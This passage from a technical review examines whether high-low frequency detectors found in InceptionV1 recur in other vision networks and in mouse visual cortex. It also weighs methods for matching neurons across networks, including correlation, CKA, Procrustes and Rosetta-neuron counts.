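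The researchers had tested curve detectors with angles as well as curves, but for high-low frequency detectors they describe no images with two textures of equal frequency and different orientation, or with a plain step in brightness. The drawings show that a change in frequency excites the neurons, but not how much weaker their response is to other kinds of boundary.

### Evidence for the edge of an object

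The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons whose weights from these detectors had the largest overall magnitude, eight took part in some form of boundary detection. The others included detectors of bumps, curve-like shapes and textures.

Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It receives strong positive weights, arranged in a vertical line, from high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change in frequency between left and right. It makes little difference which side has the fine detail, presumably because an object can be on either side of the boundary. The neuron also receives input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. A change in frequency is therefore one of several cues, and is probably most useful when the background is out of focus.

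Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors can also be informative. A shape detector may require a region to continue unbroken in some direction, and a high-low frequency detector firing there is evidence of a break. The double boundary detector 3b:314 has strong positive weights where its target pattern has a boundary and strong negative weights where the object should continue.

### Two ways to build an oriented detector

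*High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two circuits that could give a high-low frequency detector its orientation. In the first hypothesis, "equivariant→equivariant", the previous layer already contains smaller or cruder detectors of oriented changes in frequency, and the new detector refines them, just as InceptionV1 builds its late curve detectors from early ones. In the second, "invariant→equivariant", the previous layer contains only units that respond to fine or coarse texture at any orientation, and the detector's orientation comes from how the weights from those units are arranged in space.

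The two circuits should have different weights. If the detector refines an earlier one, its main input should come from units that share its orientation, so detectors of different orientations should depend on different inputs. The weights from a unit that already responds to the change should also be positive all along the line where the change occurs. If the orientation comes from placement, every detector should use the same inputs, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

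The invented weights below are of the second kind and connect a fine-texture unit to a detector that prefers fine detail on the left.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A unit for coarse texture has the same weights with the signs reversed. Suppose each unit responds with 3 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere. If the image is fine on the left and coarse on the right, the fine and coarse units each contribute (1 + 2 + 1) × 3 = 12, for a total of 24. If the whole image is fine, the left side contributes 12 and the right side −12, so the total is zero. If the fine and coarse halves are swapped, the total is −24, which the ReLU sets to zero. Rotating the weights by 90 degrees gives a detector for a change from top to bottom.

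InceptionV1's weights look much more like the second circuit. Most of the strongest weights into neuron 3a:110 come from units in conv2d2 that either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors have the same two groups of inputs, one for fine textures and one for coarse, in different spatial arrangements. The columns of weights tend to follow the 1-2-1 pattern of a Sobel filter, which the invented weights above copy, but they compare responses to texture on the two sides instead of pixel brightness.

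Olah and colleagues describe this as the simplest kind of rotating circuit, because only the detectors rotate and their inputs stay the same. In the curve circuit, both inputs and outputs have orientations, so anyone reading the weights has to consider the angle between each input and output.

### Splitting the weights into two factors

Looking at a few strong weights is a subjective way to find groups. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. In the notation used earlier, w_ij(d) is the weight from neuron i in the earlier layer to detector j at offset d. With two patterns, the approximation is

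w_ij(d) ≈ a_i · s_j(d) + b_i · t_j(d), with a_i ≥ 0 and b_i ≥ 0

The lists a and b are the channel factors, which give the share of each earlier neuron in each group. The grids s_j and t_j are the spatial factors, which show where each group excites or inhibits detector j. The calculation works like this:

1. Put all the weights into a table with one row for each earlier neuron and one column for each combination of a detector and an offset.
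2. Choose how many patterns to look for, in this case two.
3. Find the values of a, b, s and t that reproduce the table as closely as possible, without letting any entry of a or b fall below zero.
4. Find out what the neurons in each group respond to, and look at where each group's weights are positive or negative.

The published factorisation for InceptionV1 covers six detectors. With 192 neurons in conv2d2 and a three-by-three window, the table has 192 × 6 × 9 = 10,368 entries, which the factorisation approximates with 2 × (192 + 54) = 492 numbers. The researchers do not report how much of the original weights the approximation leaves out.

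The factorization allows negative numbers in the spatial factors, since inhibition is part of the circuit, but not in the channel factors. Each group is therefore a sum of neurons with no subtraction, which makes it easy to interpret. Both groups are spread over several neurons, with the five largest shares falling from 0.93 to 0.55 in one group and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the other.

An image optimised to excite the first group shows generic fine texture, and one for the second group shows generic coarse texture. The researchers call these groups the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. To check that the names apply beyond one particular texture, they drew images with a single frequency throughout a region, then varied the frequency and rotated the region. Both factors' responses depended on frequency and changed little with rotation. This directly supports the second hypothesis for the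 summed response of each group, though individual neurons may still respond more strongly to some orientations. The high-frequency factor also responds a little to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear in the images optimised for the detectors.

The low-frequency factor has positive weights where coarse detail excites a detector and negative weights where fine detail does. The high-frequency factor has almost exactly the opposite arrangement. The method partly guarantees this symmetry, so it isn't entirely a separate finding. Suppose the table contained only one pattern, w_ij(d) = c_i · s_j(d), with c_i positive for some neurons and negative for others. Since the channel factors can't be negative, the method would put the neurons with positive c_i in one group and those with negative c_i in the other, and the second group's spatial factor would be −s_j(d), the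 exact negative of the first. The method does not guarantee that one group prefers fine texture and the other coarse, or that the same two groups serve detectors of every orientation.

InceptionV1's architecture may also make the factors look cleaner than they are. The displayed weights are products of two convolutions with a bottleneck between them, a structure the researchers note is very similar to the factorisation itself. They found the same two kinds of factor when they factorised the connections from conv2d1, one layer further back. However, they concede that this calculation does not approximate the network's behaviour well, because it ignores the ReLUs in between.

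Unit 181 in conv2d2 looks like an exception. It detects a contrast between textures and already has a spatial structure, so it could be a forerunner of the kind that the first hypothesis predicts. If so, its weights to neuron 3a:70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. The actual weights mostly follow the pattern of the high-frequency group, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that unit 181 responds more strongly to fine patterns, and that the detector uses it for that reason. The slight bias could mean that the unit also contributes a little in the way the first hypothesis predicts.

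### Detectors and factors in other networks

The researchers then looked for the same detectors and factors in other networks. The table lists what they showed for each one. Depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Detectors pictured beside InceptionV1's | Weights factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | – | Yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
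| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | Yes | No |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not given | No | Yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Not given | Not given | Three candidates only | No |

Only AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have both pictured detectors and factorised weights. InceptionV4 has only the pictures, and InceptionV3 has only the weights. The pictures show single neurons, without averaging to improve the likeness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports that each network has its own family covering the full circle, at slightly different angles, but it gives tuning curves only for InceptionV1.

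In all three factorised networks, the optimised image for one factor again showed a fine texture and the other a coarse texture, and the spatial factors were close to mirror images. These networks do not have InceptionV1's bottleneck at that point, so the bottleneck can't be the reason.

The evidence from other training data is much weaker. In a copy of AlexNet trained on the Places photographs, the researchers found three candidate detectors, for changes from down to up, left to right and up to down. A family needs at least a fourth, for changes from right to left. The researchers call the three detectors approximate and did not factorise their weights. They expect to find high-low frequency detectors with most practical datasets, but this incomplete family is the only evidence they offer.

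The similar depths are also less remarkable than they look. AlexNet has so few layers that moving a detector by one layer changes its relative depth by more than ten percentage points. The detectors depend on texture units in earlier layers and are useful to boundary detectors in later ones, which restricts them to the early part of a network.

### What the comparison of wiring adds

The factorisation is harder to manipulate than the optimised images that Geirhos and colleagues altered, because it starts from the weights. If a unit in ResNetV2-50 merely looked like a high-low frequency detector, there would be no reason to expect its inputs to divide into fine textures on one side and coarse textures on the other. This evidence comes closer than anything else in the thread to the standard *Zoom In* set for showing that a circuit recurs.

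It still falls short of that standard in one respect, because the researchers tested only InceptionV1's two factors with drawings of varying frequency. For the other networks, they show only optimised images of the factors. So the only evidence that a factor in AlexNet detects fine texture in general, rather than one particular fine texture, is an optimised image.

AlexNet's wiring is also less independent of its features than it first appears. Its detectors are in the second convolutional layer, so their inputs come from filters applied directly to pixels. Such a filter can respond to stripes of one width, but it can hardly detect a change from any fine texture to any coarse one. AlexNet therefore had no earlier high-low frequency detectors to refine, and more or less had to build those in its second layer by placing filters for different frequencies side by side. ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3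 are better tests, because several layers come before their detectors and could have supplied earlier, oriented versions of them.

The researchers chose the units by eye and set the number of factors to two. Both choices make a tidy result more likely. Readers can't tell whether a network also had units with the right optimised image but different wiring, or whether three factors would have fitted better. The researchers don't say how many units they examined or rejected in each network.

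The most helpful addition would be a control that applies the same procedure to other units in the same layers, chosen at random or from other families. Voss and colleagues found that frequency is one of the main divisions in the wiring of InceptionV1's first two layers, so a split between fine and coarse inputs may also be common among units that aren't high-low frequency detectors. There is some indirect evidence that this split isn't universal, at least in InceptionV1's early vision. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues describe detectors of black and white against colour that instead combine a generic colour factor with a black-and-white factor.

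No one edited the weights to test the circuit. If it works as described, removing the negative weights from both factors should make a detector respond to uniform fine texture, and swapping the two spatial factors should reverse its preferred direction. Researchers could test both predictions in each of the networks.

All of this work comes from one group, which discovered the detectors, worked out the circuit and then looked for the same circuit in other networks. One member, Ludwig Schubert, wrote the factorisation code for both InceptionV1 and the other networks. This means that people who already expected the answer selected the units, though it is no reason to doubt the weights, which anyone with the models can inspect.

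### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested that finding a feature in artificial networks first and then in animals would be very strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors can't provide this evidence because neuroscientists already knew of curve-selective cells, so high-low frequency detectors are a better candidate.

Five years after the thread described high-low frequency detectors, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons in mouse V1 whose receptive fields have two distinct parts. They showed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons at once with a microscope that detects the calcium signals of active cells. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any picture,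 and the next day they showed the same neurons new images designed with the model. For photographs left out of training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

For each neuron they first used the model to find the image with the strongest predicted response. They then optimised 20 images that were as different as possible but still excited the neuron strongly, an approach adapted from the one that Cadena and colleagues had used on VGG19. If r_n is the predicted response to image I_n and r_best the response to the best image, the quantity to minimise is

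L = (1/20) Σ_n max(0.85 − r_n/r_best, 0) − λ · (smallest distance between any two images)

The first term disappears once every image reaches 85 per cent of the best response. The second rewards differences between the two most similar images, and λ sets its weight. Differences among the resulting images show which changes have little effect on the neuron's response. For a simulated simple cell, the 20 images are nearly identical striped patches. For a simulated complex cell, the position of the stripes varies from image to image.

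Many of the mouse neurons did neither. In one part of the receptive field, all 20 images had the same pattern. In the other part, the images looked like different crops of a larger texture, and changing the crop had little effect on the response. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They modelled it by keeping the first part fixed and filling the second with random crops from a single optimised texture.

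When shown to the mice, the 20 varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, a little below the predicted 85. The two-part images produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied images. Images that filled the whole field with crops of a texture produced only 31 per cent, so the fixed part is necessary to the description. Recordings with electrodes gave similar results, so an artefact of the microscope is unlikely.

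The two parts also differ in frequency. The texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part in about 77 per cent of the 1,200 randomly selected neurons, and lower frequencies in about 5 per cent. To see which boundaries the neurons prefer, Ding and colleagues took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. The best image had a boundary between gratings that differed only in frequency for 39 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single grating with no boundary. These test images are similar to the drawings that the Circuits researchers used, but they also include boundaries between gratings that differ only in orientation.

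### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), called the resemblance "striking" and referred in its abstract to universal visual representations. The published abstract no longer mentions units in artificial networks, and the more cautious wording suits the evidence better.

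The mouse neurons and the high-low frequency detectors have broadly similar preferences. Both respond to fine detail on one side and coarser detail on the other, and both respond strongly at the edges of objects. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's authors, contrasts the mouse neurons with classic simple and complex cells, which respond to edges defined by brightness.

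The mouse neurons differ from InceptionV1's detectors in several details. InceptionV1's detectors combine generic fine texture with generic coarse texture, whereas a mouse neuron responds best to one particular pattern in its fixed part. When Ding and colleagues replaced this pattern with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55 per cent. The neuron also has a preferred texture in the other part, since textures borrowed from other neurons reduced the response to 74 per cent. The texture part contributes more than the fixed part. Blanking out the texture part left 33 per cent of the response to the best image, while blanking out the fixed part left 74 per cent. In InceptionV1, the weights for fine and coarse texture are nearly symmetrical. Ding and colleagues also describe no family of rotated copies that covers every direction, which was one of the defining traits of the detectors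 in mixed3a.

The frequency effects in photographs are also modest, though they have the expected signs. Across natural image patches, the median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the frequency in its fixed part was −0.14, and the median correlation with the frequency in its texture part was 0.09.

The experiments with bird outlines and with frequency used the model's predicted responses, not recordings from mice. The model is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, so it might favour boundaries between frequencies for the same reasons that InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues reduce this worry by showing that a different model architecture produces much the same varied images, and by testing those images and the two-part images in mice. The preference for frequency boundaries still needs to be tested in mice.

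Mice may also be a special case. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* notes that complex spatial features seem to appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. Finding such neurons in mouse V1 therefore doesn't imply that they exist in monkey or human V1, though they could exist in a later area. Ding and colleagues say that researchers should compare mice and primates on this point.

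They did not set out to test a prediction from the Circuits thread, and they draw the parallel only in their discussion. One advantage is that their method could have revealed some other structure, since they weren't searching for high-low frequency detectors. But nobody decided beforehand how similar a mouse neuron would have to be to count as the same feature.

Ding and colleagues also studied some wiring in the mouse, using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with electron microscope reconstructions of the connections between cells. Their measure of how much a neuron's 20 images vary was higher in receiving neurons than in sending neurons, by an average of 0.16 across 706 connected pairs. The average difference was 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting, and the gap between 0.16 and 0.14 was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).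 This suggests that neurons become more tolerant of variation from one connection to the next. But the connected pairs involve only 19 sending neurons, too few to reconstruct the several inputs of any one two-part cell. It is therefore still unknown whether the mouse arranges separate fine and coarse texture cells side by side, as InceptionV1 does, or refines cells that already have two parts.

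## How recurrence is measured between networks

The Circuits researchers identified high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 by looking at optimised images. This method doesn't count the neurons that lack a counterpart, and it depends on the judgement of people who know what they hope to find. Other researchers show the same images to two networks, record every neuron's responses, and pair the neurons by a fixed rule.

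### Correlating neurons over the same images

The usual measure of likeness between neuron i in network A and neuron j in network B is their correlation:

c_ij = average of (x_i − μ_i)(y_j − ν_j) / (σ_i τ_j)

Here x_i and y_j are the two neurons' responses to the same image, or to the same position in an image. Their mean responses are μ_i and ν_j, and their standard deviations are σ_i and τ_j. The correlation is 1 if the two responses always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the responses, which makes sense for networks with ReLUs, because doubling a neuron's responses and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

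Here are invented correlations between two layers of three neurons each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Best-match pairing pairs each neuron in A with its most highly correlated neuron in B, even if that neuron is already paired. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 is paired with B3, so the average correlation is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.87. One-to-one matching uses each neuron in B at most once and maximizes the total correlation. This pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average of (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.70.

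The whole difference comes from A2. Network A may have two neurons for something that B detects with one, in which case the best-match figure describes A2 more fairly. But that figure doesn't reflect that nothing in A resembles B2. If we start from B instead, the best matches are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and the average falls to 0.70.

One-to-one matching could easily understate how much two networks share a family of detectors. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, spaced unevenly around the full circle of orientations. If another network covered the circle with eight, at least two of the ten would be matched to unrelated neurons. A detector tuned halfway between two of InceptionV1's would probably correlate only moderately with either.

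### Correlated neurons that detect different things

A high correlation can also overstate how similar two neurons are, as Olah and colleagues warned in *Zoom In* with their example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector. The correlation depends on the choice of images as well as on the neurons. Suppose a fur detector in one network outputs 1 for any fur and 0 otherwise, and a dog detector in another outputs 1 for any dog and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show furry dogs, 10 show fur without dogs and 890 show neither, the correlation between the two detectors is 0.95. If the set instead has equal numbers of furry dogs, hairless dogs, fur without dogs and pictures with neither, the correlation is zero.

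Researchers need images that contain one candidate feature without the other, since more photographs of the same kind will keep showing dogs and fur together. A neuron that looks like a curve detector might instead detect round objects, because many of the photographs that most activate InceptionV1's neuron 3b:379 show clocks. Arcs drawn on a plain background would distinguish these two possibilities, and drawn angles would distinguish a curve detector from a corner detector. A neuron that looks like a high-low frequency detector might instead detect object boundaries in general. A suitable test would compare its response to a change in texture at constant average brightness with its response to a step in brightness between two plain areas.

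### Four copies of one network

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the first systematic attempt at neuron matching. They trained four AlexNet-based networks on ImageNet, differing only in their random starting weights. They removed AlexNet's division into two branches, so that any grouping of neurons would have to arise in training. The four networks reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues then recorded every neuron's responses to the ImageNet validation photographs and compared neurons in the same layer of different networks.

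The table gives the share of neurons in one network that had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

By this standard, 83 per cent of first-layer neurons had a counterpart, but only 8 per cent of fourth-layer neurons did. The standard is lenient, since a correlation of 0.5 means that a linear prediction from one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. The best first-layer matches had correlations near 1, and the worst were near 0.3.

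The second layer matters most here because the Circuits researchers later found AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors there, and Pospisil and colleagues found a unit there tuned to sharp convex outlines. Almost two thirds of the layer's neurons had a match above 0.5, so such detectors could plausibly form again in a second training run. But the rest did not recur even by this standard, and the figures don't identify which neurons those were.

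For most first-layer neurons with high correlations, best-match pairing and one-to-one matching chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks use different numbers of neurons for the same group of features. If one network has six filters for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the leftover filter with a neuron that can be almost unrelated to it.

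They tested whether correlation was too crude by using mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one neuron's response reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relation is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Mutual information doesn't help distinguish the fur detector from the dog detector, though, because two neurons that fire for the same photographs also have high mutual information.

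Li and colleagues also allowed a neuron in one network to correspond to several in another. They predicted each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that favours small and zero weights, as in sparse coding. The predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons for each neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Many neurons with no one-to-one match therefore seem to correspond to a small group. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

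All four networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. The experiment therefore measures how much the random starting weights matter, not whether neurons recur across architectures or tasks.

### Comparing whole layers

Many later comparisons give a single score for the similarity between two layers instead of matching neurons, which is convenient when the layers differ in size. One widely used method, SVCCA, finds weighted combinations of neurons in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates how similarly each network responds to every pair of images, then measures how well the two tables agree. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another with a small trained layer and test whether the combination still works.

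*Contravariance Theory* (2026) summarizes findings that when vision networks are trained on similar hard tasks, the early layers of one tend to resemble the early layers of another, and likewise for middle and late layers. However, high similarity scores between layers don't show that the networks contain the same neurons.

Suppose network A has one neuron for upward curves, with response x, and another for fine texture, with response y. In network B, before the ReLU, one neuron computes (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2. B's responses are A's, rotated by 45 degrees and reflected. The distance between the responses to any two images is the same in both networks, so CKA gives a perfect score. But neither of B's neurons is a curve detector. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, every correlation between a neuron in A and one in B has magnitude 0.71.

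Layer width can also distort the scores. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a wide layer may look similar to every layer in another network, because its many dimensions can partly fit very different response patterns. Its method matches all the layers of two networks jointly, instead of finding the best partner for each layer separately.

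A low similarity score does not prove that a feature is missing, because two layers can have a few dozen similar directions and still differ in most other respects. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a 2021 comparison using CKA found that convolutional networks and vision transformers diverge in their early layers and converge in later ones. Yet an early layer of a transformer contains features that respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do.

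### Stricter scores for early layers

The closest thing to a direct measurement of early layers comes from Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, who put neuron matching and layer scores on one scale. They record the responses of two layers to the same images in tables X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. They then find the matrix M that minimises

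‖X − YM‖²

and report the correlation between X and YM on images left out of the fit. The differences lie in what M may do:

- With linear regression, M can be any matrix, so each neuron in X can be any weighted sum of the neurons in Y.
- With the Procrustes method, M can only rotate or reflect the responses, which preserves all distances between images.
- With a permutation, M can only reorder the neurons, which is one-to-one matching.

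If the layers have different numbers of neurons, "soft matching" replaces the permutation and lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners.

The comparisons covered ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19, mostly on ImageNet. They paired two copies of the same design with different starting weights, and also networks of different designs. Between copies, all three scores (linear regression, rotation and permutation) were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than rotation, and permutation scored lower than both. Layers at similar depths also corresponded best across designs, even with soft matching.

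In the example above, a rotation hid that the curve detector was missing. As a test, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's responses and matched the neurons again. If trained networks shared only the overall geometry of a layer, the rotation shouldn't change how well the neurons match. The table shows the lowest and highest permutation scores across each network's convolutional layers.

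| Network | Original neurons | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation nearly always lowered the scores, so individual neurons do recur to some extent. But in some layers the scores stayed fairly high after rotation, even though a rotated "neuron" is an arbitrary mixture of the original ones. A permutation score of 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence that individual neurons recur than it seems, and it is hard to interpret without a rotated baseline.

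Untrained networks provide another baseline. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145 per cent in the first half of the layers and by 494 per cent in the second half, but in the earliest convolutional layers it made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers compute a nearly linear function of the image even with random weights, so a simple transformation can align them. Untrained networks have no Gabor-like filters, so a high layer score at this depth can't be evidence of them.

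Most of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before the networks reached their best accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it comes more from image statistics and architecture than from the final solution to the task, which fits the experiments on first-layer filters and random labels. They see this as a challenge to the idea that hard tasks make networks alike by leaving few good solutions. *Contravariance Theory*, which develops that idea mathematically, still cites the permutation scores as evidence for it. Both accounts predict these scores, so the scores alone can't show which is right.

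They also compared copies of each network on 17 sets of unusual images, including pictures whose textures had been replaced. Early layers were about as similar on these images as on ordinary photographs, while later layers diverged. This helps somewhat with the correlation objection, because altered images can break up features that normally occur together. But the result relies on the Procrustes score, which doesn't measure whether individual neurons match. A stronger test would be to pair neurons using ordinary photographs and then check whether the same pairs still agree on the altered ones.

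Two choices limit what the study shows about particular detectors. Kapoor and colleagues used only each neuron's response at the centre of each image. This makes the calculation feasible, but two detectors of the same curve would correlate poorly if one responded a few pixels to the side. In vision transformers, they analysed only the class token, a summary vector that collects information from all the patches. Rotation did not affect the matching there, so copies of a transformer don't seem to share individual neurons in that vector. The curve features described earlier are in the patches, which the study did not compare.

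### Rosetta neurons

Neurons that recur across very different networks are called Rosetta neurons. Dravid and colleagues introduced the name in 2023 for units shared by a range of vision models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counts them in much larger models. It defines two neurons as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most highly correlated partner. In the small example above, A1 and B1 qualify, as do A3 and B3. A2 does not, because it correlates most with B1, which correlates most with A1.

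This rule discards many accidental pairings without requiring every neuron to have a match. But it sets no minimum correlation, so a mutual pair could still be weakly correlated.

For vision, the researchers matched transformers that analyse images with transformers that generate them. The analysing models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families and had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The researchers produced 50,000 images with the generating model, spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and gave the same images to the analysing model. They compared the neurons inside each transformer block's multilayer perceptron, the part that processes each patch separately.

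The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with twice as many neurons has about 1.5 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by about a quarter. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend, which is good evidence that the matching procedure doesn't create the pattern by itself.

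Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model of limited capacity. They suppose that a network gains by giving a feature a neuron that responds to little else, and that the gain is larger for important features. If s_r is how cleanly a neuron isolates the r-th most important feature and w_r is the feature's importance, the network maximises

Σ_r w_r log(1 + s_r), with Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

for some constant κ. If importance falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, the best solution isolates features only up to a cutoff rank r_0:

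s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1 for r below r_0, and 0 beyond it

The most important features take up much of the network's capacity, and the cutoff grows only as N^(1/β). Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Features beyond the cutoff share neurons in ways that differ between networks, so matching can't detect them. If edges and curves are among the most important features, they should be among the first to recur, but this is an extrapolation from the model.

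The researchers also tested whether the shared neurons each detect a single visual feature. At each model size, they took about 1,000 OpenCLIP neurons, half of them Rosetta neurons. They gave a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. The share of neurons for which it found one rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. This is a rough measure, because a neuron may also respond more weakly to something that doesn't appear in its top images.

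In a separate experiment with language models, the researchers tested one Rosetta neuron against labelled data. They used its responses to identify nearly all the JavaScript in a collection of computer code, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98. This kind of test can distinguish a JavaScript detector from a detector of web code in general. To address the correlation objection fully, the researchers would have needed to run the same test on the neuron's partner in the other model.

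The matching covers all layers of each transformer, but the main results combine them into a single count, so a reader can't tell how many of the shared neurons are in early layers. The study also includes no convolutional classifiers like InceptionV1.

### Surveys of filter shapes

Another way to compare many networks is by their weights rather than their responses. Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* (2022) collects more than 1.4 billion three-by-three filters from hundreds of trained networks and compares the distribution of filter shapes across tasks, types of image, architectures and depths. It concludes that pretraining can succeed on almost any kind of image if the dataset is large and varied enough. It also reports that many published models contain degenerate filters, which can make a network less robust.

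Babaiee and colleagues studied depthwise convolutions, in which each spatial filter acts on a single channel and a separate step mixes the channels. They analyzed millions of these filters and found that most fall into a few groups resembling differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. In later work on "master key filters", they reported that filters from a network trained on one dataset still work well when held fixed in a network for another dataset, even in deep layers.

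These surveys include early layers, but finding the same filter shape in two networks doesn't show that they share a feature, because what a filter detects beyond the first layer depends on its input. A grid with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right detects a vertical edge if its input is pixel brightness. If its input is the response of a fine-texture unit, the same grid is part of a high-low frequency detector. Two networks could therefore build quite different detectors from identical collections of three-by-three grids.

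### Universal dimensions in 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models, more than any other response-based study here. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and a few other designs. The researchers ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model and made a table of how similarly the model responded to every pair. They then approximated each table with 50 non-negative dimensions, using a method related to the factorisation that the Circuits researchers applied to weights. Each dimension gives every photograph one number, so the researchers could compare dimensions across models without matching neurons.

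They matched dimensions one-to-one between models and scored each by how well it recurred in the other 161. To correct for chance, they shuffled the order of the photographs in one model, matched the dimensions again, and counted only agreement above the level this usually produced. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same model gave a median score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

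In their data, the choice of matching rule had little effect on average scores. Best-match pairing never selected 43 per cent of the dimensions, yet it raised the scores by only 0.012 on average, and the two rules ranked the dimensions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.978. The large gap in the three-neuron example therefore shows what can happen but doesn't estimate the usual error.

The comparison with untrained networks is a bigger problem for claims of universality. Dimensions from untrained networks hardly recurred in trained ones, with an average score of 0.047 against 0.030 for random noise. But untrained networks scored 0.223 when compared with each other, slightly higher than the 0.196 for trained networks. Agreement within a group of networks can therefore arise from architecture and image statistics alone. Trained networks share different dimensions from untrained ones,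 which is stronger evidence that training matters.

Volunteers looked at the top photographs for 1,059 representative dimensions. They could not identify any property for 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4 per cent of those that recurred most. The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, for example as animals or food.

These results come from the penultimate layer, just before the classifier's output. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier points, one of them a tenth of the way through each network. At every depth, the dimensions that recurred more were also easier to interpret, and their content became more semantic in later layers. The method suits early layers less well, because a dimension gives one number to a whole photograph and so can't represent a curve of a particular orientation at a particular place,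 as a curve detector does.

### Testing matched neurons with drawings

None of these large comparisons seems to single out curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors, or to test its matches with drawings that would distinguish these detectors from the alternatives. Researchers have shown drawn shapes to InceptionV1, AlexNet and a vision transformer, but only to one network at a time. For high-low frequency detectors, correlation could explain any matching score more easily than it could explain the factorised weights from AlexNet and ResNetV2-50.

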